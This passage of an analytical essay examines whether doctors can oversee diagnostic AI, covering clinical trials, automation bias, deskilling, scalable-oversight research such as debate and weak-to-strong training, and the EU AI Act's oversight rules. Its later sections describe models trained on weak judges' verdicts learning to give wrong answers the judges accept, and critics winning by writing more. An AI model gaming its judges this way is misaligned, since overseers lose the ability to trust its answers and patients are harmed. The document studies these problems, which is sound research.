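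In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor started with a wrong answer and, after seeing the right one, still gave a wrong one, either the same or different. The kidney trial had the same problem on a larger scale, with doctors who started with a wrong answer staying wrong in 93 of the 178 cases in which GPT-5 offered the right one. Even assuming GPT-5 agreed with every initial answer that was right, doctors rejected at least 38% of its correct suggestions. At that rate, they would lose about 290 right diagnoses over 1,000 cases, in which GPT-5 would make only about 229 errors for them to correct.

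The formula counts every diagnosis equally, which may undervalue the doctor's checking. In the example with 80 errors, checking would still be worthwhile if each correction prevented about one and a half times as much harm as each bad override caused. A doctor who catches heart attacks the model missed and sometimes mislabels a harmless rash could easily meet that condition. No trial here weights errors by the harm they cause.

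Written cases also remove the doctor's main advantage, which is direct contact with the patient. Someone has already questioned the patient, examined them and decided which findings to write down, so the doctor and the model have the same information. In a clinic, the doctor might notice that a patient is short of breath after crossing the room, or doubt the account of how an injury happened. Doctors may therefore correct more of the AI's errors in practice than in these trials. But they would do so by examining patients and taking histories, which language models have not taken over. The trials give much less reason to think that patients need a doctor who can draw up a better list of diagnoses than the model from the same notes.

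### What loss of skill does to the check

Deskilling should lower c, because a doctor who knows less will recognise fewer of the AI's errors. It could raise or lower w, because less skilled doctors might reject more right answers that they no longer understand, or reject fewer because they have stopped questioning the AI. The table gives invented examples for an AI that makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases.

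| Who checks | c | w | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Skilled doctor who overrides freely | 40% | 5% | 32 | 46 | 94 |
| Skilled doctor who overrides rarely | 40% | 1% | 32 | 9 | 57 |
| Less skilled doctor who overrides rarely | 20% | 1% | 16 | 9 | 73 |
| Less skilled doctor who overrides freely | 20% | 8% | 16 | 74 | 138 |

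A doctor who loses skill but also becomes more deferential to the AI goes from 94 errors to 73. This counts against the retained-expertise view, which treats deference as a danger. Results are worst when a doctor has lost skill but is still as confident as before, and best when a skilled doctor knows when not to override the AI. If that skilled doctor loses skill, errors rise by 16 per 1,000 patients.

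Deference seems the more likely result. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, by Zewe, describes an MIT experiment in which the people who did worst without an AI deferred to it most. But they had less skill to begin with, and someone who has lost a skill may behave differently. An older consultant whose knowledge has faded may be just as sure of it as before.

The best kind of checker also becomes less useful as the AI improves. When the AI makes 10 errors per 1,000 answers, a skilled doctor who overrides only 1% of its right answers corrects four errors and introduces about ten. Keeping doctors in practice would not fix this unless it also made them far better at knowing when they were wrong.

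### A million cases

People who want doctors to keep their diagnostic skills can reply that even a low error rate affects many patients when an AI handles many cases. An AI with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 errors in a million cases. If deskilling cut the share of these errors that doctors correct from 40% to 20%, they would catch 2,000 instead of 4,000.

A health service shouldn't dismiss 2,000 misdiagnosed patients because the percentage is small, but scale also multiplies the number of right answers that doctors wrongly override. The AI gives 990,000 right answers, so if the less skilled doctors override 0.2 percentage points fewer of them, that cancels out the extra errors. The argument from scale works only for doctors who already override almost no right answers, because for all others a million cases means a larger loss from checking.

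Checking also takes time that doctors could spend on other patients, which is a drawback on the reallocation view. If each check took nine minutes, as a case did in Goh's trial, a million checks would take 150,000 hours. That is about 38 hours for each error corrected at the higher value of c and 75 hours at the lower one. Glancing at the AI's answer would be much quicker but would probably catch fewer errors.

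Checking individual cases is also a poor way to find an AI's systematic faults. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program (not a language model) that warned hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell from them how often it was wrong overall.

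A hospital would learn more by following up a random sample of patients. In 10,000 cases, an AI with a 1% error rate should make about 100 errors, and a rise to 200 would be unmistakable. Staff could check many of the diagnoses against later test results or the course of the illness, even if they couldn't diagnose as well as the model. Where no such evidence exists, they would have to rely on experts' judgment or on methods designed to help people assess systems more capable than themselves.

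### When good models give bad advice

So far the most common failure has been ignoring good advice, but doctors also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

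Doctors could choose whether to look at the AI's recommendations. Those who received only the original recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received some altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Three of the six cases were the same for both groups, so if scores on those were similar, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one.

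The trial can't show whether training helps because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained doctors for comparison. Untrained doctors might have done worse. In another trial, which Bentegeac and colleagues cite, Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in a lower-middle-income country similar training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. Such doctors could occasionally be misled by the model and still score much higher than they would without it.

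Citations can make bad advice more persuasive. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, some doctors began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's citations supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These are small numbers, and the doctors may have judged a citation supportive because they already found the answer convincing. Still, hospitals often favour AI that cites its sources because they assume doctors can use the citations to catch mistakes, and a passage about the right disease may look like proof without supporting the particular answer.

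The MIT researchers found clinicians harder to mislead. They showed skin images, along with AI predictions and several kinds of explanation, to primary care clinicians and to people without medical training. The non-experts believed the language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong explanations did not mislead the clinicians. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasoning against it, while a non-expert uses the reasoning to form an opinion.

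This is some of the best evidence for the retained-expertise view, because it suggests that medical knowledge protects people from plausible nonsense. However, non-experts decided whether a mole was cancerous while clinicians listed possible skin diseases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise. It also provides no direct evidence about clinicians who once had the knowledge and lost it.

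Expertise doesn't always protect doctors from wrong AI suggestions. The doctors in Chanda's study, who worked in dermatology, followed them, and so did experienced mammography readers. But in the kidney trial, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw a bad suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so fewer answers were at risk. How often doctors follow a wrong suggestion probably depends on how convincing it is and how sure they were before they saw it.

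*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists relied more on AI under time pressure, though more experienced pathologists seemed to rely on it less. A hospital that uses AI to increase the number of patients each doctor sees could therefore weaken doctors' checks on the AI even if no doctor loses any skill.

### Dividing the cases

If doctors often make a better system worse, one remedy is to stop asking them to check it. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for giving doctors and AI separate jobs. The AI could handle straightforward cases alone and doctors the rest. Or the doctor could question and examine the patient before the AI works on the diagnosis. Scottish eye screening already uses the first arrangement.

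Whether this helps depends on how well someone can separate the difficult cases from the straightforward ones. Suppose the AI's 80 errors in 1,000 cases consist of eight among 800 straightforward cases and 72 among 200 difficult ones. If doctors take over the difficult cases and get 30% of them wrong, they make 60 errors, and the total falls from 80 to 68. Doctors don't override any of the AI's correct answers in the other 800 cases, and they diagnose 200 patients instead of 1,000.

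If the doctors' skill fades and they get 40% of the difficult cases wrong, total errors rise to 88, more than if the AI handled every case. Dividing the cases therefore makes unassisted skill more important, because a doctor working alone on a difficult case has no AI answer to fall back on. It also takes away the 800 ordinary cases on which doctors built that skill, so a hospital would have to provide practice in some other way.

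Deciding which cases to leave to the AI is also hard. Language models have often been as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their confidence is a doubtful guide. The MIT researchers found that AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did much better when there were atypical symptoms or unrelated features in the image. That suggests sending atypical patients to doctors, but somebody first has to notice that a patient is atypical, and a headache that seems ordinary but has an unusual cause would go to the AI.

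Language models may be better than doctors at diagnosing rare diseases. The retained-expertise view assumes that AI handles these diseases badly, which would be a reason to send them to doctors too. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called RaDaR and reports a randomised trial of it with 84 doctors from 28 hospitals, of whom 76 finished. Doctors who could use both RaDaR and the internet were right about 21 percentage points more often than doctors who had only the internet. RaDaR's training included tens of thousands of published cases, while a doctor may never have seen a patient with a particular rare disease.

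Chen and colleagues also gave RaDaR the past records of 113 patients, one visit at a time. In 61% of cases, it listed the right disease at an earlier visit than the one where doctors first recorded suspecting it. In 13%, it failed to identify the disease. The model could list up to ten diseases each time, which made it easier to include the right one, but in a real clinic someone would have had to investigate the others. All of these patients eventually got a diagnosis, so the study provides little evidence about diseases that no one can diagnose. It does suggest that doctors should have AI's help with difficult cases, even if they remain responsible for them.

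According to epocrates, a medical reference service, one paper argues that AI alone may soon be better at five basic cognitive tasks of medical care than doctors, including doctors who control an AI. Two of the paper's four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care. The prediction is compatible with the trials, but the trials mostly measured answers to prepared cases. An AI working alone would also have to get the right information from patients who may be confused, frightened or embarrassed.

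### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Doctors then practise on every patient, and the hospital could use the continuous record of their unassisted performance to detect deskilling early. The MIT researchers found that people deferred more when they saw the AI's explanation before trying themselves, and recommend asking for the user's hypothesis first.

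The trial by Everett and colleagues, which compared doctors who saw the AI's analysis first with doctors who made their own assessment first, was less encouraging. The order made no significant difference to overall scores, but doctors scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect patients most, when the AI went first. Doctors who went first still benefited from reading the AI's analysis afterwards, with their scores on these parts rising in 52 cases and falling in 12.

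Having doctors answer before they see the AI's advice probably raises both c and w. A doctor with a firm opinion is better able to notice a bad suggestion but also more likely to reject a good one. In the kidney and dermatology studies, all the doctors who saw AI advice had answered first, and a large share of them ignored correct advice. So the best order depends on how accurate the AI is. An independent opinion is valuable if the AI is about as accurate as the doctor, but if the AI is much better, the doctor's first guess mostly leads them to reject correct advice.

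When the doctor answers first, that answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but its answers still seemed to shift towards what the doctor had written. If the AI echoes the doctor, the main advantage of having two opinions is lost. The obvious solution is to withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own.

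Doctors may also try less hard when they know help is coming. In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, while the group that never had AI was right 37.2% of the time. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally skilled. The AI group had somewhat less experience, and chance may explain part of the gap, but some doctors in that group may have treated their first answer as a formality. If so, records of such answers would understate doctors' skill, and answering before seeing the AI's suggestions would be less useful practice.

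A hospital could limit these drawbacks by asking doctors to diagnose before seeing the AI's answer in only some cases, perhaps one in ten. It could use those cases to track how well doctors diagnose unaided, and show the AI's answer first in the rest. Trainees would need to diagnose first in a larger share of cases, because they are still learning the skill and a senior colleague will usually review their decisions.

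The hospital could also change what happens when the doctor and the AI disagree. In the trials, doctors had to choose between their own answer and the AI's, but in practice they can often order another test or ask a colleague. The doctor who corrects 32 of the AI's 80 errors in 1,000 cases and spoils 46 of its right answers disagrees with it at least 78 times. If further tests could settle all 78 disagreements correctly, the hospital would keep the 32 corrections and avoid the 46 mistakes, leaving 48 errors instead of 94. The doctor would not have to diagnose better than the AI, but would still have to question enough of its wrong answers without questioning everything.

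## Experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger AI

Most doctors in the kidney trial were specialists in full practice, yet they rejected more than a third of GPT-5's correct suggestions. This raises the possibility that no level of clinical skill will be enough once AI is clearly better than the people checking it. Computer scientists who work on this problem study scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

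A weaker judge can go on overseeing a stronger AI if judging an answer is easier than producing one. Someone who can't solve a sudoku, for example, can still check a finished grid in a minute. Some diagnoses can also be checked this way, because a blood test can confirm a rare disease that the doctor would never have thought of. A scan that the AI reports as clear is harder to check. If people can recognise a correct diagnosis only when they could have reached it themselves, they can't oversee an AI that is better at diagnosis than they are, and keeping up doctors' diagnostic skills only delays that point.

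The general record of people working with AI is discouraging. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did better than the human alone when the human was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments predate today's language models and used fairly simple systems.

### Doctors who edit an AI's answers

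OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests language models on health conversations, using marking criteria written by physicians. Physicians given models' answers as a starting point could improve those of older models, but not those of newer models released months later. Marking against a checklist may favour models' long answers, but this would have applied to the older models too.

A Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), looked at supervision more directly. A language model called g-AMIE used text chat to question actors playing patients, without giving them any medical advice. It then wrote a clinical note with its proposed diagnoses and a plan. An experienced primary care doctor read the conversation and the note, edited whatever seemed wrong and decided whether to send the patient the result. For comparison,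 a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the model's job in the same 60 scenarios. The supervisors did not know who had written which note.

| Author of the note | Scenarios in which editing improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 4 of 60 |
| Early-career doctors | 12 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 10 of 60 |

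The supervisors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 scenarios. They had less to correct in its notes because it put the right condition first in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the early-career doctors and 63% for the other group. This would be expected if judging a diagnosis takes much the same ability as making one.

However, supervisors often edited g-AMIE's notes to shorten them rather than to correct a diagnosis, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses. This could have lowered the ratings without putting any patient at risk. Supervision also took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, the kind of saving the reallocation view depends on.

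### Testing laypeople against experts

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to study the problem, for which medical advice was already the standard example. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was trained on a vast amount of writing about illness and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on the internet. But it was trained to imitate internet text, so it often answered as a stranger would. People who know less than the model can't easily train it to do better, because they can't tell when it has given the best advice it can.

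Cotra contrasted this with the board game Go. The program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players can't reliably recognise as good, but it could learn them because every game ends in a win or a loss, which gives it an automatic score. Health advice has no such score.

Cotra therefore suggested "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group trains or judges the model, with whatever help the researchers can devise. The experts take no part until the end, when the researchers use their judgments to see how well the method worked. A method that let laypeople match doctors might keep working once the model had surpassed doctors too, but nobody would then be able to check the results. One commenter objected that the most likely failure is an answer that looks good to its judges but isn't.

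In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. They answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after questioning the AI, which was right 75% of the time alone. Before questioning the AI, half of them read its arguments for both possible answers. This did not reliably improve their overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions the AI got wrong.

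A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results, as people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer did worse. They think participants probably succeeded by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. A doctor can do the same with an AI that has gaps in its medical knowledge, but this helps less as those gaps close.

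### Debate between two AIs

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to make judging easier. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. The judge only has to understand the flaw in an argument once the opposing AI has pointed it out, rather than find it alone.

Suppose one AI attributes a 70-year-old woman's new headaches to migraine, and another attributes them to giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The second AI points out that her jaw aches when she chews and that a blood test shows inflammation. The first has to explain these findings another way. A doctor who had not thought of arteritis can check both facts and may then see which diagnosis fits better.

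Early experiments with debate had mixed results. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate between humans did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in two studies. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88%, but the debaters had information that the judges lacked. When judges had the same information, the gains shrank or vanished. This last result is more relevant to diagnosis, because a doctor can usually read the same notes as the AI.

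*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people with no expertise in the subject. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

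The improvement is real, but the judges still did poorly. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates, and with so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the subject. The single adviser also argued for the wrong answer as often as the right one. A good diagnostic AI is right far more often than that, so debate would have to beat simply accepting the AI's answer, and this experiment did not test whether it does.

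When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Few hospitals could afford several judges for every patient, but some might be able to afford them for cases where two AIs disagree.

### Critiques written by AI

In a simpler method, one AI answers the question and another says whether the answer is right and why. The judge reads both and gives a verdict. Studies from 2022 and 2024 found that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist.

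*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming tasks and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote both the answer and the critique, and the weaker model judged the answer. In one pair, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles itself, and the stronger model 62.5%. The judge scored 14 points higher (out of 100) at telling right answers from wrong ones when it had a critique than when the stronger model only defended its answer.

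This is good evidence that judging an answer can be easier than producing one, at least for puzzles in which the judge can test the answer against worked examples. In three of the five pairs, critics helped judges accept fewer wrong answers while rejecting hardly any more right ones. Doctors failed to achieve both in the trials with language models. Almost all of the benefit came from the first critique, so a hospital might not need a long debate.

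In the other two pairs, critics made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that these critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked the answers much less often after a critic gave its opinion, and tended to summarise that opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a doctor who reads a second AI's opinion could easily do the same.

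### Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

Debate and critiques help the judge with individual answers. Weak-to-strong training asks whether a strong AI can learn to do better than the people who teach it. Researchers usually use a small model in place of the people, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Train the small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
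2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how good it could have been.

The result is the share of the gap that the large model recovers:

gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − weak supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, two generations older. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's score and the score GPT-4 gets when trained on correct labels. For example, if those scores were 60% and 90%, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 75%. The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like judging advice.

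In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported much better figures for two small models. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week. Anthropic then used a team of AI agents, which *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes as proposing and testing their own ideas. The agents reached 97% after five more days, but the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

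If something similar works in medicine, a model could learn from ordinary doctors' diagnoses and become better than any of them, because their careless mistakes differ and would partly cancel out. Mistakes that most doctors share would not cancel out, so if nearly all of them mistook early arteritis for migraine, the model would probably learn to do so too. Measuring how much of the gap has been recovered also requires correct answers, which somebody has to supply.

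### When the gap in ability widens

Several of these methods work less well as the AI gets further ahead of its supervisor. In the chess experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, larger models trained by the same supervisor recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that training improved a model more when its supervisor was closer to it in size.

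In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker judge could oversee a stronger AI through debate. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They calculated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with a 400-point gap in general ability, and less often with stronger systems. Encouragingly, more capable models were better judges but no more persuasive as debaters, so equal gains in debating did not cancel out the gains in judging.

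Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a very small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The results don't closely follow the judges' order of ability, but the weakest judge's sharp decline fits an older idea, which DeepMind's paper credits to Irving and Askell, that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. A judge below that level may do better to ignore the debate.

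Training an AI on a weak judge's verdicts creates a further problem, because the AI can learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The more the judge approved of the solution, the higher the first copy's reward and the lower the critic's. At its best, the model trained this way solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% after training without a critic and 77.3% after training on the true answers.

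The critic also kept the judge useful for longer. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. An even weaker judge was fooled sooner, though an extra round of argument made up for this. In early runs with no length limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more. Doctors' ratings of an AI's diagnoses are a similar training signal. If doctors lose skill, learning to sound convincing to them could be easier for the AI than learning to be right.

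### What the judge still has to know

None of these experiments asked clinicians to judge arguments about a diagnosis, so they apply to medicine only indirectly. The doctor in the arteritis example does not need to think of the disease, but must find out whether the woman's jaw really aches when she chews, since the AI may have invented it. The doctor must also know or look up whether that symptom is strong evidence of arteritis. Checking takes less skill than making the diagnosis, and the skill is somewhat different. Margondai and colleagues treat checking as a separate ability that probably fades without practice and that schools and universities do not teach.

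Judges' existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 improved accuracy by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views but by only 4.7 among sceptics. A doctor with sound general knowledge may likewise benefit more from a debate than one with patchy or outdated knowledge.

Arguments are less useful when the evidence is an image. Two AIs can dispute whether a faint shadow on a mammogram is a tumour, but a doctor who can't see the difference can judge little except how well each AI argues. Debate doesn't help when both AIs make the same mistake, because the doctor never learns there was anything to dispute. That could happen often if the AIs share training data.

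These methods can lower the skill that oversight demands, but they still depend on clinical expertise. No one knows how far that expertise could decline before the methods stopped working. Researchers could find out by having specialists, family doctors, students and doctors long out of practice judge the same AI debates about past patients with confirmed diagnoses. If family doctors did as well as specialists, the reallocation view would gain considerable support. If only specialists did better than they would by simply accepting the AI's first answer, the methods would need the expertise that some people hope they will replace.

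### Checking results against biopsies and follow-up

Hospitals can also oversee an AI without judging its individual answers, by tracking patients until a biopsy, a later test or the course of the illness shows what was wrong. If the AI suspects pancreatic cancer for reasons no doctor can understand, the hospital can still count how many of those patients turn out to have it. These outcomes are medicine's closest equivalent to the result of a game of Go.

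The count takes time, and patients may be harmed before it is complete. The Swedish breast-screening trial needed up to two years of follow-up after each normal result to see whether a cancer appeared. By then, a hospital would probably have replaced its language model. If the new model questions patients, testing it on stored cases works less well than it does for scans, because a stored record contains only answers to questions somebody asked.

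A harder problem is that doctors rarely test patients the AI has cleared. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a cancer, and the AI flags 80 of them along with 500 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 580 and confirm 80 cancers. The biopsies show that 500 of the alarms were false, but they don't reveal the 20 cancers the AI missed.

Testing a random 1,000 of the 9,420 patients with a negative result would find about two missed cancers. Two cases would show only that the AI had missed between 2 and 68 cancers in all. Doctors also can't justify a biopsy in someone with no sign of disease, so they would have to use a safer test or wait for symptoms. Some patients will move away or die of something else before symptoms appear.

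Treatment can also make it hard to tell whether a diagnosis was right. A patient who takes antibiotics for a suspected chest infection and recovers may have had a virus that would have cleared up anyway. For many minor illnesses, nobody ever finds out whether the diagnosis was correct. Follow-up therefore works best for diseases that eventually become obvious, such as cancer.

Many of the "true" answers are experts' opinions. A pathologist decides whether biopsied tissue is cancerous, specialists' grades were the standard for autonomous eye screening, and physicians wrote HealthBench's marking criteria. If such experts lose skill, the standard gets worse, and an AI that is right when they are wrong will appear to be wrong.

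Some outcomes, such as whether a patient is alive five years later, take little expert judgment to assess, but they are weaker evidence of whether a particular diagnosis was correct. Where expert judgment is needed, a health service could rely on a fairly small group of experts who label cases independently of one another and without seeing the AI's answer. This would cost far less than maintaining every clinician's diagnostic skill, but it would fail if those experts also came to depend on AI. For example, if pathologists mostly accepted one program's diagnoses, a later program trained on those diagnoses could inherit the first program's errors. Comparing the later program with the pathologists' reports would then show agreement despite the errors.

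## The legal duty to oversee medical AI

The European Union's AI Act will soon require hospitals to provide human oversight for most diagnostic AI they use, though nobody yet knows how much expertise people need to oversee an AI that outperforms them. Malpractice law applies later, when a harmed patient sues. Together, these laws largely determine who must check the AI and who is held responsible when the check fails.

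### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the duty between the provider, which makes the AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In medicine the deployer is usually a hospital or clinic. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current text.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

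Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities.

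Neither article requires a clinician to check every result. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy, so a clinic with autonomous eye screening could probably comply by tracking referral rates and having someone re-read a sample of the negative results. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no similar rule for cancer diagnoses.

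### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the vast majority of medical AI meets both conditions, including imaging and decision-support software. The main exceptions are low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves.

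The law therefore probably covers nearly all polyp detectors, mammogram readers and retinal screening programs. It probably doesn't cover a general chatbot if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis, even if doctors use it that way. So the law may require the least oversight of the systems that doctors ask the widest range of questions.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending law postponed them to 2 August 2028 because the necessary technical standards and assessment bodies were not ready. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Systems already on the market by 2 August 2028 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030. A private clinic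 could therefore use an unchanged polyp detector for years without meeting Article 26.

The EU may also narrow these duties before they apply. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. It may limit Article 14, but not Article 26. Industry groups wanted medical AI to comply through device law alone, but legislators refused. But Taylor Wessing notes that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and leave the AI Act a limited role.

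### Whether a deskilled clinician could be competent

The Act's list of definitions does not include competence. The table lists the abilities in Article 14, with an estimate of how much diagnostic skill each one needs.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Diagnostic skill needed |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Some, although statistics reveal many faults |
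| Stay aware of automation bias | None |
| Interpret the output correctly | Some |
| Ignore or override the output in a particular case | None to do it, a great deal to do it well |
| Stop the system | None |

A radiologist who has read mammograms with AI for ten years might now find only half as many cancers without it. On a narrow reading of the Act, she would still be competent if she were fully qualified, had taken the maker's training course, knew about automation bias and could switch the system off.

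On a more demanding reading she is not. Under Article 14, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, and she cannot do that for a cancer the AI has missed if she would not recognise it herself. This reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but the narrow one is easier to enforce because a hospital can show an inspector a training certificate. No court can have settled the question for medical devices, because the duties do not apply to them yet.

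The demanding reading might also disqualify people who have lost no skill. Taib and colleagues tested experienced English readers, who still overlooked most of the cancers the AI had missed when they used its help. If that is not effective oversight, more practice without AI may not be enough to achieve it.

The 2026 amendments moved slightly towards the narrow reading. Article 4 used to require makers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, meaning a working knowledge of what AI can do and how it can cause harm. They must now support the development of that knowledge but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Even the old rule covered only the understanding of AI, so it would not have preserved clinicians' ability to read a mammogram.

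Hospitals could define competence more concretely by setting a minimum caseload, as English breast screening does, or by regularly testing staff without AI. Sánchez suggests such tests but points out that nobody knows how often to hold them or how large a decline they could detect. Makers could also ask for these tests in a system's instructions, which the Act requires to describe the oversight the system needs and which hospitals must follow. Makers would have a selfish reason to set demanding conditions, because they could more easily blame a hospital that ignored them.

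### A check that people may not be able to deliver

Ben Green criticised this kind of law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many policies let governments use algorithms as long as a person has some control over the final decision. Legislators assumed that this person would prevent harm from the algorithm, but they had hardly examined whether people can. Green argues that if people can't, the policy makes matters worse by reducing scrutiny of the algorithm without correcting its faults.

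Evidence from medicine partly supports the premise. Doctors and radiologists in experiments missed many of the AI's errors, and doctors often made a good language model's answers worse. Sánchez adds that a hospital can satisfy a rule requiring a "human in the loop" by having someone countersign the AI's recommendation without examining it.

Green's conclusion applies less well to medical devices than to the government algorithms it was about. An independent body has to assess most medical AI before sale, and the AI Act also sets requirements for accuracy, training data and monitoring. So the human check is one safeguard among several. But a regulator might accept a weaker system because a doctor is supposed to catch its mistakes. To guard against this, regulators could require test evidence that the intended users catch the AI's mistakes when it is wrong.

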